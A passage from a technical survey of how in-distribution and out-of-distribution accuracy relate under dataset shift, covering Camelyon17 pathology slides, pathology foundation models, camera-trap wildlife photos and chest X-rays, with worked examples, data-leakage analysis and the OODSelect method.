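The same network's accuracy can vary considerably with the random seed. Koh and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, from scratch with ten different seeds. Its accuracy averaged 93.2% on ID validation data (standard deviation 5.2 points), 84.9% at the fourth hospital (3.1) and 70.3% at the fifth (6.4). The training data and objective were identical in all ten runs, so this variation is a case of underspecification.

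But seeds can't explain all of the spread among Miller and colleagues' models. Averaging ten runs reduces a standard deviation of 6.4 points to about 2, but R² didn't change. Some architectures and settings evidently do better at the new hospital than others with the same ID accuracy.

Stopping at the best ID validation accuracy raised R² from 0.39 to 0.77, so part of the spread seems to develop late in training, after ID accuracy has stopped improving. Miller and colleagues do not identify the mechanism. A tighter trend does not necessarily mean a more accurate model. Koh and colleagues got higher test accuracy when they used the fourth hospital's data, rather than ID data, to decide when to stop, even though stopping that way barely tightens the trend in the table.

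Pretraining on ImageNet removed almost all of the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. One possible reason is that the pretrained models all had high ID accuracy, so the small differences between them were unlikely to predict large differences in OOD accuracy. This can't be the full explanation, though, because the models trained with colour augmentation also had high ID accuracy, and their R² was far higher.

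Colour augmentation randomly alters the colours of the training patches to imitate differences between hospitals. It raised both average OOD accuracy and R², and averaging over seeds then removed most of the remaining scatter. Of all the changes Miller and colleagues tried, this one gives the most direct evidence that staining is the cause. They warn that the trend might not extend to less accurate models, because none of the augmented models had low ID accuracy.

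General-purpose robustness methods did not help. Koh and colleagues treated each training hospital as a group and tried three of them:

| Method | ID validation accuracy | OOD test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Group DRO | 93.7 | 68.4 |
| IRM, which seeks features that support the same classifier at every hospital | 91.6 | 64.2 |
| CORAL, which makes the features' statistics similar across hospitals | 95.4 | 59.5 |

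CORAL had the best ID accuracy and the worst test accuracy. It scored 10.8 points below ERM on the test set, a gap more than three times its standard error and so unlikely to be due to chance variation across the ten seeds. At the fourth hospital, however, CORAL and IRM tied for the highest accuracy at 86.2%, against 84.9% for ERM. A developer who chose a method by its accuracy there would have picked one of the two that did worst at the fifth hospital.

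Koh and colleagues conclude that some models do well both on ID data and at the fifth hospital, but that researchers cannot reliably identify these models from the training and validation data. They ask anyone submitting results on Camelyon17 to run ten seeds, instead of the three they ask for on their other datasets.

### Are ten test slides too few?

Miller and colleagues also considered whether the scatter could come from the small number of slides in the OOD test set. Its 85,054 patches come from only ten slides, and patches from one slide show the same piece of tissue, dyed and scanned together. A model that misclassifies one patch is likely to misclassify many others from the same slide, so the test could contain much less information than 85,054 independent patches would.

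A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of how much less:

effective number of patches = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of patches, *m* is the number per slide (about 8,500) and ρ is the correlation between a model's errors on two patches from the same slide. If ρ is 0.1, the 85,054 patches give as precise an estimate as about 100 independent ones, and the standard error of a 70% accuracy is 4.6 points instead of 0.16. If ρ is 1, the model gets each slide entirely right or entirely wrong, so the patches are equivalent to ten independent ones and the standard error is 14.5 points.

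Miller and colleagues simulated such dependence to see how it affects a normally tight trend. They used only the airplane and cat images from CIFAR-10 and its re-collected version, CIFAR-10.2. From each test set they drew *k* images per class and randomly distorted them to make 10,000 test images, many of them variants of the same originals. The linear fit was very poor with one or two originals per class. R² was 0.66 with few originals and 0.94 with many (100 or 500 per class).

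They also did the reverse, building the training set from near-duplicates and leaving the test set unchanged. Even with only two originals per class, R² was 0.89. Repetition in the test set therefore disturbed the trend much more than repetition in the training set did.

The simulation supports the idea that having few slides can blur a trend, but this is not enough to explain the weak trend on Camelyon17. Camelyon17's R² of 0.40 is lower than the simulation's 0.66, even though ten slides with thousands of distinct patches are a more varied test than a handful of distorted images. This comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ. The earlier table provides stronger evidence, since colour augmentation raised R² to 0.95 on the same ten slides. If the number of slides alone were responsible, changing the training would have made no difference.

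The two explanations can also work together. A model that depends on the stain makes errors that cluster by slide, so ρ is high and the test is noisy. Training with varied colours weakens this dependence, which also reduces the correlation between errors.

Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides, which held about 6% of the test patches, into the training set and tested on the other nine. Average accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, closing about half of the gap to ID accuracy. This suggests that the hospital's patches are not simply harder, although the results still varied widely between seeds (standard deviation 9.8 points).

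### A rising branch that turns into a falling one

The wide scatter means that ID accuracy says little about OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues made a stronger claim, that on Camelyon17 higher ID accuracy sometimes comes at the expense of OOD accuracy. They tested it in four steps:

1. They took the ten DenseNet-121 networks that Koh and colleagues had trained with different seeds.
2. They froze each network except for its last layer, a linear classifier that turns the network's features into a decision.
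3. They retrained this layer by ERM from ten random starting points, and recorded the result after each number of epochs from one to ten. This gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 models.
4. They repeated the retraining with a penalty that makes classifiers rely on different features. Each run trained 24 classifiers side by side, for a total of 24,000 models.

The penalty is necessary because ERM tends to find similar solutions each time, which leaves most of the plot empty. Write *h* for the features that the frozen network computes from a patch *x*, and *g*ᵢ for the *i*-th classifier. The training loss is

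*L* = *L*(classification) + λ *L*(diversity)

*L*(diversity) = Σₓ Σ_{i<j} ∇ₕ*g*ᵢ(*h*) · ∇ₕ*g*ⱼ(*h*)

The gradient ∇ₕ*g*ᵢ(*h*) gives how much the classifier's highest class score would change with a small change in each feature. If two classifiers both respond only to the first of two features, with gradients (3, 0) and (3, 0), their dot product is 9. If one responds only to the first feature and the other only to the second, with gradients (3, 0) and (0, 3), their dot product is 0. Reducing the sum of these dot products over all 276 pairs of classifiers makes the classifiers sensitive to different features, while the classification loss keeps them accurate. Teney and colleagues chose λ = 10 and the number of classifiers because these values gave a wide range of ID accuracies.

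They plotted each of the ten networks separately. In each plot, the ERM models clustered at high ID accuracy, and their OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. This decline came from varying the number of epochs, while the retraining seeds made little difference. The models trained with the penalty covered a much wider range. Including them showed that OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy, then peaked and fell.

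A small calculation shows how both branches can come from one set of features. Suppose a linear classifier adds up three features, each with random variation of standard deviation 1. Cell shape differs from its midpoint by 1.5 in the direction of the correct class, at every hospital. Stain does so by 1 at the training hospitals and by 0 at the new one, where it is uninformative. The third feature is irrelevant everywhere. Accuracy is then Φ(signal / noise), where the signal is the weighted sum of these differences and the noise is the square root of the sum of the squared weights:

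| Weight on shape | Weight on stain | Weight on irrelevant feature | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 95.9 | 92.3 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 96.4 | 89.4 |

In the first three rows, the classifier discards noise and improves at both the training hospitals and the new one. After that, it can raise ID accuracy only by using the stain, which only adds noise at the new hospital. The last row is the best possible classifier for the training hospitals, so ERM approaches it with enough data and training. OOD accuracy falls only over a narrow range of ID accuracy, as it does for the real ERM models.

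In ordinary training, the decline is small compared with the differences between networks. In their supplement, Teney and colleagues show close-ups of the ERM models for the fourth hospital. Each covers only about three percentage points on either axis, so the decline there is a few points at most. In the plots for the fifth hospital, the OOD axis runs from 45% to 70% for some pretraining seeds and from 65% to 90% for another. For ERM models, the choice of network therefore matters much more than the number of epochs used to train the last layer.

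### Why final epochs give a vertical line

Wenzel and colleagues had also tested Camelyon17 and found that their models fell on a vertical line, with nearly equal ID accuracies and widely different OOD accuracies. Teney and colleagues reproduced this line with their own ERM models by plotting only those trained for ten epochs and putting all ten pretraining seeds in one panel.

In an invented example, training the last layer takes one network from 96% ID and 72% OOD accuracy to 97% and 70%, and another from 96% and 82% to 97% and 80%. Each network gains one ID point and loses two OOD points. A plot of only the final epochs has one point at 97% and 70% and another directly above it at 97% and 80%. It shows the 10-point OOD difference between the networks but not the decline within each, which took place between epochs.

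The vertical line reflects real differences between networks, but a plot of final epochs can't show whether longer training raises ID accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy. Selecting models by ID accuracy before plotting them creates the same problem, because it leaves only a narrow range of high ID accuracies.

Teney and colleagues acknowledge limits to their evidence. The decline is clearer for some of the ten networks than for others, and for some it shows only in the close-ups. Even with the penalty, large parts of the plots contain no models. They applied the penalty only to last layers because training whole networks with it would take a great deal of computation, so they do not know whether networks trained that way would show the same pattern. They also can't estimate how common inverse correlations are. They aimed to prove that such cases exist, and they found more on four of five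 other datasets. Salaudeen and colleagues have since found inverse trends on subsets of Camelyon17.

The trade-off is also specific to this type of model and training. Teney and colleagues note that the best methods for Camelyon17, which build in knowledge of the task, exceed both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in their plots.

The ID validation set is also weak because its patches come from the training slides, so a classifier can gain ID accuracy by learning peculiarities of those 30 slides. Some of the decline might therefore also appear on new slides from the three training hospitals. If so, the decline is partly ordinary overfitting, which an ID test on new slides would have revealed.

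### Pathology foundation models still encode the hospital

To classify tumours, most developers now train a small classifier on the features of a pathology foundation model, a large network pretrained on many slides. With so much pretraining data, these models might have learned to ignore the stain.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested this on ten models. They used 2,000 patches covering five cancer types from five medical centres, and looked up the 50 patches with the most similar features for each one. Their robustness index is

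*R* = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

If 30 of the 50 neighbours share a patch's cancer type and 40 share its centre, the index is 0.75. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, with 1.2. The table shows four others, with the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on their features to predict either the cancer type or the centre:

| Model | Robustness index | Accuracy, cancer type (%) | Accuracy, centre (%) |
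|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9 | 98.7 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0 | 99.3 |
| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3 | 95.6 |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4 | 96.0 |

Across the ten models, those that predicted the cancer type better also tended to predict the centre better. The cancer-type accuracies are ID accuracies, because the test patches came from the same centres as the training patches. De Jong and colleagues therefore doubt that these accuracies would hold at new centres, but they did not test this.

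They traced errors back to the centre. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a patch the most common label among its neighbours, so one can check which centres the neighbours behind a wrong answer came from. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of them would come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the problem with a larger benchmark, PathoROB, which used tissue from 34 centres. All 20 models tested had robustness deficits, some of which led to serious diagnostic errors. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises the models' scores as ranging from 0.463 to 0.877, on a version of the index where 1 means full robustness. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). Standardising the stain colours and removing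 differences between centres from the features reduced the loss of accuracy across centres, but did not eliminate it.

A model can encode which hospital a slide came from without doing harm if the classifier on top ignores that information. The risk is greatest when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data, for instance because one hospital supplies most of the tumours. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) varied this correlation for six foundation models on four datasets. Hospital information affected the predictions for whole slides, and the size of the effect depended on the model and on the method for combining patches. ComBat, a common statistical correction, did not consistently improve the results. Koh and colleagues' version of Camelyon17 can't be used to test for this risk, because each hospital has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches.

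Other results are more favourable. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found that twelve foundation models were consistently more robust than older convolutional networks, although the largest were no better than mid-sized ones. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested models on sarcomas, a rare group of tumours, under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several foundation models performed fairly well, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. This is consistent with the gain Koh and colleagues got from a single slide. Such controlled changes are an easier test than a new hospital, where patients and procedures also change.

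Further training can also remove some of the information about the hospital from a model's features. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) raised the PathoROB index of every model it covered by 0.048 to 0.366, with the largest gains on Camelyon slides. The scores levelled off at around 0.9. On another of the benchmark's datasets, the features separated the tissue classes less well afterwards, but the loss was small compared with the gain in robustness.

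## iWildCam and Terra Incognita: wildlife photos from new camera sites

On one large collection of wildlife photos, ID and OOD scores either rose together or seemed almost unrelated, depending on how researchers split the photos between the training set and the ID test set. The photos come from camera traps, which stay in one place for months and take pictures when heat or movement triggers them. Koh and colleagues describe how ecologists typically train a model on photos from existing cameras and then use it on photos from new ones.

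### Why models learn the site as well as the animal

A camera trap photographs the same background thousands of times, from the same angle and in a few kinds of light. Each site also has its own mix of animals. Suppose one training camera overlooks a waterhole where eight out of ten animals are deer. A network that recognises the waterhole can predict "deer" whenever it can't identify the animal, and it will usually be right. This shortcut is useless at a new site, and it causes errors if the site looks like the waterhole but most of its animals are coyotes.

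Some species can be much more common than others at a single site. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, gathered photos from 546 cameras and found that the two most common species at a camera made up about 71% of its photos on average. A model that ignored the animal and always guessed the camera's most common species would therefore be right at least 35% of the time on average. Lighting and camera placement vary between sites too. *Is conservation AI ready?*, a study of automated identification in Colombia, lists infrared illumination among the conditions that can change while the species stays the same.

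Mesnage, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Copy‐Paste Augmentation Improves Automatic Species Identification in Camera Trap Images*, tried to keep a model from associating animals with their backgrounds. They cut animals out of photos from the training sites, pasted them onto empty photos from the test sites, and added 500 of these composites per species to 500 real photos. The score at the test sites rose by about 8% in relative terms, averaged over ten random choices of sites, though eight species did substantially worse. The overall gain suggests that the model had relied on backgrounds, but some of it could have come from the composites doubling the size of the training set.

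### Terra Incognita: the loss at new cameras

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how much accuracy a classifier loses on photos from new cameras. Their dataset has 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. They used a single region so that the surroundings would vary between cameras while the species stayed mostly the same.

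Ten cameras supplied both the training photos, taken on even days, and the ID test photos, taken on odd days. The team alternated days because a single cut-off date would have put different seasons, with different vegetation and animals, in the two sets. Nine other cameras supplied the OOD test photos, and the team used photos from one more to help decide when to stop training.

They fine-tuned Inception-v3, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, either on whole photos or on crops around the animal. These are its accuracies in percent, leaving out empty photos:

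| Input | Training cameras | New cameras | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photo | 80.9 | 59.0 | 22.0 |
| Crop around the animal | 91.9 | 80.4 | 11.4 |
| Crops, using the most confident answer in each burst | 92.9 | 84.2 | 8.7 |

Cropping removes most of the background and halves the loss in accuracy at new sites. Some loss remains, perhaps because a crop still contains some background and has the same lighting and camera angle as the whole photo. But the relative increase in error is larger for crops (140%) than for whole photos (115%).

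Beery and colleagues found that the overall species mix was similar in the two test sets, so different species frequencies probably didn't cause the loss. More photos from the same ten cameras helped little. Accuracy on crops from new cameras was 80.6% with a quarter of the training photos, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Detecting animals carried over to new cameras better than identifying their species did. A detector's average precision, which measures how well it locates animals, was about 77% at the training cameras and 71% at the new ones.

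### iWildCam and its scoring

Miller and colleagues trained many models on iWildCam-WILDS, a larger dataset with cameras around the world, to see whether models that do better at the old cameras also do better at new ones. Its 129,809 training photos come from 243 cameras. The ID test set has 8,154 other photos from the same cameras, and the OOD test set has 42,791 photos from 48 other cameras. Each model chooses among 182 classes, including "no animal".

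The usual score on iWildCam is macro F1, because accuracy would mostly reflect the common species. For each class, F1 combines precision with recall, the share of the class's photos that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class in the test set, so a species with two photos counts as much as one with two thousand.

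Suppose a test set has 80 photos of deer, 18 of foxes and 2 of ocelots. A model gets every deer and fox right and calls any ocelot it fails to recognise a fox:

| Ocelots recognised | Accuracy (%) | F1, deer | F1, fox | F1, ocelot | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 98 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| 1 of 2 | 99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 2 of 2 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

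One photo changes accuracy by one percentage point and macro F1 by 0.12 or more. In a real evaluation, *Reevaluating Automated Wildlife Species Detection* (2025) reports that a model had an accuracy of 62% but a macro F1 of only 0.28. The model failed on every photo of 26 of the 90 species.

Many iWildCam classes have ten or fewer test photos, so Miller and colleagues found wide error bars. They gave each class a margin of error based on its number of photos, averaged the margins, and divided by the square root of the number of classes. A class with ten photos gets a margin of about 0.31, so macro F1 on a test set with 100 such classes would have a margin of about 0.031. With 1,000 photos per class, it would be about 0.003. They describe the method as somewhat pessimistic, but the common alternative, resampling the test photos at random, drops some rare species and biases the score.

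Wrong labels add further noise. Many iWildCam labels describe a whole video, so the empty frames after a fox walks out of view are still labelled "fox". A model that correctly predicts "no animal" for those frames is marked wrong, while one that recognises the site and predicts the species usually seen there may be marked right. To reduce this noise, Miller and colleagues tested only on frames labelled "no animal" and frames in which a separate detector had found an animal with at least 95% confidence. This raised R² by only 0.01 or 0.02. Newer datasets also contain such errors. *DeepFaune New England*, which introduces a classifier for northeastern North America, reports that 5 of 500 training images checked by hand were empty despite an animal label.

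### Two rising trends

Even with this noise, OOD macro F1 rose with ID macro F1. R² was 0.881 for the 66 networks pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 for the 63 trained from scratch (correlations of about 0.94 and 0.73). Measurement error may account for some of the looser fit in the second group, so its lower R² is weak evidence that ID and OOD performance really diverge.

The pretrained networks scored higher on both tests and followed a different line from the others, possibly because ImageNet contains more varied camera angles. But on the FMoW-WILDS satellite images, pretrained networks followed the same line as networks trained from scratch.

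Fine-tuned networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, tended to lie above the trend line for those trained without it. But the networks with the best scores on both tests used no weight decay. For networks trained from scratch, the error bars were too wide to tell whether weight decay affected the trend.

### How leakage can hide a trend

Miller and colleagues had also tested an earlier version of the dataset, and there the trend was far less pronounced. The fine-tuned networks formed a nearly vertical line, with high ID scores and widely different OOD scores. Both versions tested OOD performance on separate cameras. They differed in how they divided the photos from the training cameras:

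- Version 1.0 assigned individual photos at random to the training set or the ID test set.
- Version 2.0 assigned whole dates at random, so all the photos that a camera took on one day went to the same set.

Camera traps often take several photos within seconds. The random split could put one frame of a burst in the training set and the next in the ID test set, both showing the same animal in nearly the same pose. Because of this leakage, a network can label the test frame correctly by matching it to a training frame, even if it could not recognise that animal on another day.

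A small example shows the effect on a plot. Suppose 90% of the ID test photos in the random split have a near-copy in the training set. Three models have different accuracies on photos without a near-copy, given in the second column. In the third column, all three are right on 99% of the near-copies. In the fourth, model A is right on 100% of them, B on 98.5% and C on 97%:

| Model | ID accuracy, no near-copies | ID accuracy with leakage, equal on near-copies | ID accuracy with leakage, unequal on near-copies | OOD accuracy |
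|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 95.1 | 96.0 | 40 |
| B | 70 | 96.1 | 95.7 | 50 |
| C | 80 | 97.1 | 95.3 | 60 |

The models' OOD accuracies are the same in all three cases. Without leakage, ID accuracy rises one point for each point of OOD accuracy. With leakage and equal performance on near-copies, the models keep their order, but a 20-point difference in OOD accuracy corresponds to only 2 points of ID accuracy, so a plot of OOD against ID accuracy looks almost vertical. With leakage and small differences in performance on near-copies, the ID ranking reverses, and the model that does worst at new cameras scores highest on the ID test.

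The experiments on the two versions differed in more than the split. For version 1.0, Miller and colleagues used smaller images, slightly different learning rates and training times, and no filtering of mislabelled frames. They are confident that the split is the main cause of the difference in results, though they did not vary these settings one at a time. Filtering cannot explain much of the difference, since it changed R² little on version 2.0. The split could also explain part of the vertical line on Camelyon17, since its ID test patches overlap with training patches.

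Splitting by date is not a complete remedy. Version 2.0 still has some near-duplicates, especially empty frames that the same camera took at similar times on different days. Older archives may also lack usable dates. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, worked with 48,364 British camera-trap images, of which only 38% had file names that identified the burst or time. The procedure for separating training and test images had three steps:

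1. Link images whose file names show that they come from the same burst or a short period at one camera.
2. Link images that look alike, either because a pretrained network gives them very similar features or because their compact image fingerprints nearly match and their features are fairly similar.
3. Treat every chain of linked images as one group, and assign the whole group to training, validation or test.

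This gave 27,357 groups. A check found no near-duplicates of training images left in the held-out set, but 16–18% of the held-out images still showed a view that also appeared in training, with different content. The background can therefore still help a model on the ID test.

Leakage can also affect an OOD test. Fergus planned to test the classifier on 21,640 images from MammalWeb, a citizen-science project, but found that 1,039 of them (4.8%) were exact copies of images in the classifier project's own archive, most of them in the training set. Removing every burst that contained a copy left 20,212 images. The check could not detect resized or re-saved copies.

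### No clear trend between two single cameras

Unlike Beery and colleagues, Wenzel and colleagues treated each camera location in Terra Incognita as a separate dataset. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on one location and tested them on another. They found no clear trend for networks trained at location 46 and tested at location 38.

Images from one camera are much less varied than images from the 243 in iWildCam. A network trained on a single background can't learn from examples that the background doesn't matter, and how much it relies on the background may depend on chance. The test location also has its own mix of species, whereas a test on dozens of cameras averages over many such mixes. These differences could explain the missing trend, but Wenzel and colleagues did not test whether they do. Salaudeen and colleagues later found that ID and OOD accuracy were inversely correlated on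 one subset of Terra Incognita.

### Current classifiers at new sites

Many studies still don't measure performance at new sites. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026) reviewed 201 journal articles on AI for camera traps and found that only 62% tested models beyond their training data, a share that has not changed since 2020. The reported losses ranged from 6 to nearly 70 points, but they come from different metrics and kinds of new data, so the range doesn't give a typical loss. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which introduces a detector for British mammals, cautions that the detector's high ID scores do not show how it would perform at a new site, with a new camera model or in another season.

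The British classifier from *Standing on Open Shoulders* correctly identified the species or an empty frame in 88.8% of the cleaned MammalWeb images. Its macro F1 on ID test crops was 0.991. A version with a newer pretrained network scored 0.994 on the ID crops and 90.6% on MammalWeb. Rare species are a problem for this OOD score too. For example, all three red squirrel photos in the MammalWeb test came from a single burst.

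Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested four models on photos from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. DeepFaune-SSA first finds animals with MegaDetector, a general animal detector, and then names them with a classifier trained on African photos. The two YOLO models do both steps at once. SpeciesNet is a global system that also works in two steps. Their results in percent:

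| Model | Correct species, all three countries | Correct species, Malawi | Photos in which it found an animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-SSA | 90.1 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| YOLOv10x | 55.6 | 48.8 | 76.6 |
| YOLO26x | 54.7 | 46.9 | 75.5 |
| SpeciesNet | 53.0 | 34.2 | 97.7 |

The YOLO models failed to find an animal in about a quarter of the photos. Fergus attributes their disadvantage to the one-step design, since they were trained on the same African photos as DeepFaune-SSA. But MegaDetector was also trained on millions of photos from other projects, so the extra data may explain part of the difference.

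SpeciesNet scored low in Malawi partly because the test counted broad answers as wrong. It named a species in only 57% of the photos, and 93.6% of those names were correct. For most of the rest it gave a broader answer, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. Its score is therefore not directly comparable to the 34.2% accuracy of a model that always names a species.

The loss for DeepFaune-SSA is also smaller than it first appears. Its macro F1 was 0.991 on the ID test and 0.902 in the three new countries, but the ID score covers only how well it names animals in ready-made crops, while the other covers the complete system. On ID photos, the complete system had an F1 of 0.916 when scored on each animal it located, and many of its apparent errors were real animals that nobody had annotated. The ID and new-country tests count errors differently, so they do not establish how much accuracy fell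 at the new sites.

Average scores can also hide large differences between cameras. Jeon and colleagues tested BioCLIP 2, a model trained on images and names of organisms, without further training on the camera-trap photos. They told it which species to expect at each camera and averaged its accuracy over those species. This average exceeded 90% at 161 of the 546 cameras but was only 50–80% at another 162. Among 20 cameras chosen to represent the full range, accuracy ran from 55.8% to 97.7%. The model's average confidence at a camera only moderately predicted its accuracy there.

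Accuracy can fall over time even when a model is trained on labelled photos from the same camera. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned BioCLIP 2 on a camera's earlier photos and tested it on the next period. Accuracy fell at all 20 cameras, from 75.8% to 53.2% on average, and from 66.0% to 11.4% at one of them. The earlier photos contained few examples of many species, and the animals and vegetation changed over time.

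A more careful method, which trained only a small set of added weights and corrected for unequal species frequencies, raised the average to 82.2%. The same method averaged 90.4% when trained on photos from every period, though that training set was larger and also included examples of the later conditions.

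## Chest X-rays: a positive overall trend that hides negative ones

On chest X-rays from a new hospital, models with higher ID accuracy tend to have higher OOD accuracy overall but lower accuracy on a large subset of the images. One possible cause is that a network can tell which hospital an X-ray comes from and use this to guess the diagnosis.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

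*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A network trained to identify the source of an image was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used a metal marker that technicians place beside the patient, but it could also identify the source from most regions of an image alone.

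Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the combined NIH and Mount Sinai data, 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the images without it came from the NIH. Ranking the test images by hospital alone therefore gave an AUC of 0.861.

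To isolate this effect, the team drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two hospitals. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but its division between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai (%) | Pneumonia rate, NIH (%) | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
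| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The order of the five networks at Indiana is the reverse of their order at the training hospitals. However, the networks were trained on different data, so they do not form a trend across models in the usual sense. The Indiana figures are also imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images show pneumonia, and even the 95% confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

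With the natural pneumonia rates, the two scores rose together. Networks trained on NIH images, Mount Sinai images or both had ID AUCs of 0.750, 0.802 and 0.931, respectively, and Indiana AUCs of 0.725, 0.756 and 0.815. Within each hospital, the network trained on both did about as well as the one trained only there, so its high score on the combined test must have come largely from telling the hospitals apart. It still did best in Indiana, perhaps because its training images were more varied. The two scores can therefore rise together even when models use a hospital-specific shortcut.

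The problem persists even when all the training images come from one hospital. A network could tell whether a Mount Sinai X-ray came from the emergency department or an inpatient ward with no errors on the test images, partly because the two used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so where an X-ray was taken is also a clue to the diagnosis.

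### How OODSelect searches for a falling trend

Salaudeen and colleagues looked for negative trends hidden within positive overall ones. They trained 1,800 models on X-rays from four datasets to tell whether an image shows an abnormal finding. They then tested the models on 71,433 images from a fifth dataset, MIMIC-CXR, and found a correlation of 0.86 between ID and OOD accuracy.

Their method, OODSelect, searches the OOD images for a subset of a given size on which this correlation is as low as possible. It requires labels for the OOD images but no information about patients or scanners:

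1. Build a matrix *Z* with one row per model and one column per OOD image. The entry *Z*ᵢⱼ is 1 if model *i* classifies image *j* correctly, and 0 otherwise.
2. Give every image a weight *s*ⱼ, which is 1 if the image is in the subset and 0 if it is not. The accuracy of model *i* on the subset is then Σⱼ *Z*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ / Σⱼ *s*ⱼ.
3. Choose a subset size *S* and look for the weights that minimize

   corr(ID accuracy, accuracy on the subset) + λ(*S* − Σⱼ *s*ⱼ)²

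4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so during the search the weights can take any value between 0 and 1, and an optimizer adjusts them in small steps. The second term penalizes a total weight other than *S*, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without this penalty, the optimizer could settle on a handful of images. Both accuracies are on the probit scale. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose among its results, and the remaining 20% for the final correlation.

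Here is an invented matrix with four models and six images, using plain percentages for simplicity:

| Model | ID accuracy (%) | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Image 6 | Accuracy, all six (%) | Accuracy, images 4–6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 67 |
| B | 70 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 67 |
| C | 80 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
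| D | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 67 | 33 |

The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is 0.95 over all six images, but −0.89 over images 4, 5 and 6, the selection (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). Image 4 is the only one on which the better models do worse. Every model is right on image 5 and wrong on image 6, so adding these two to image 4 changes neither the order of the models nor the correlation. The same can happen in a real search, so the size of a subset with a negative trend can overstate the number of images on which better models do worse.

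### Subset sizes in seven test sets

On the X-rays, OODSelect found a subset of 55,000 images (77% of the total) with a correlation of −0.60. A smaller subset of 40,000 images (56%) had a correlation of −0.97.

The positive overall trend must then come from the remaining images. Suppose that with each additional point of ID accuracy, OOD accuracy rises by 0.5 points overall but falls by 0.1 points on the 77%. OOD accuracy on the other 23% must then rise by about 2.5 points. A small loss on most images and a large gain on the rest would fit the reported correlations. Correlations alone can't show how large the loss is, because even a correlation of −0.99 is compatible with a decline of a fraction of a point.

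Salaudeen and colleagues ran the same search on six other test sets. PACS tests models trained on photos, paintings and cartoons on sketches, while VLCS combines four collections of everyday photos. The table gives the largest subset they report with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Its last column uses rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models and so gives outliers less influence:

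| OOD test set | Images or comments | Largest subset | Share (%) | *r*, full set | *r*, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77 | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47 | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41 | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30 | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
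| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27 | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25 | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
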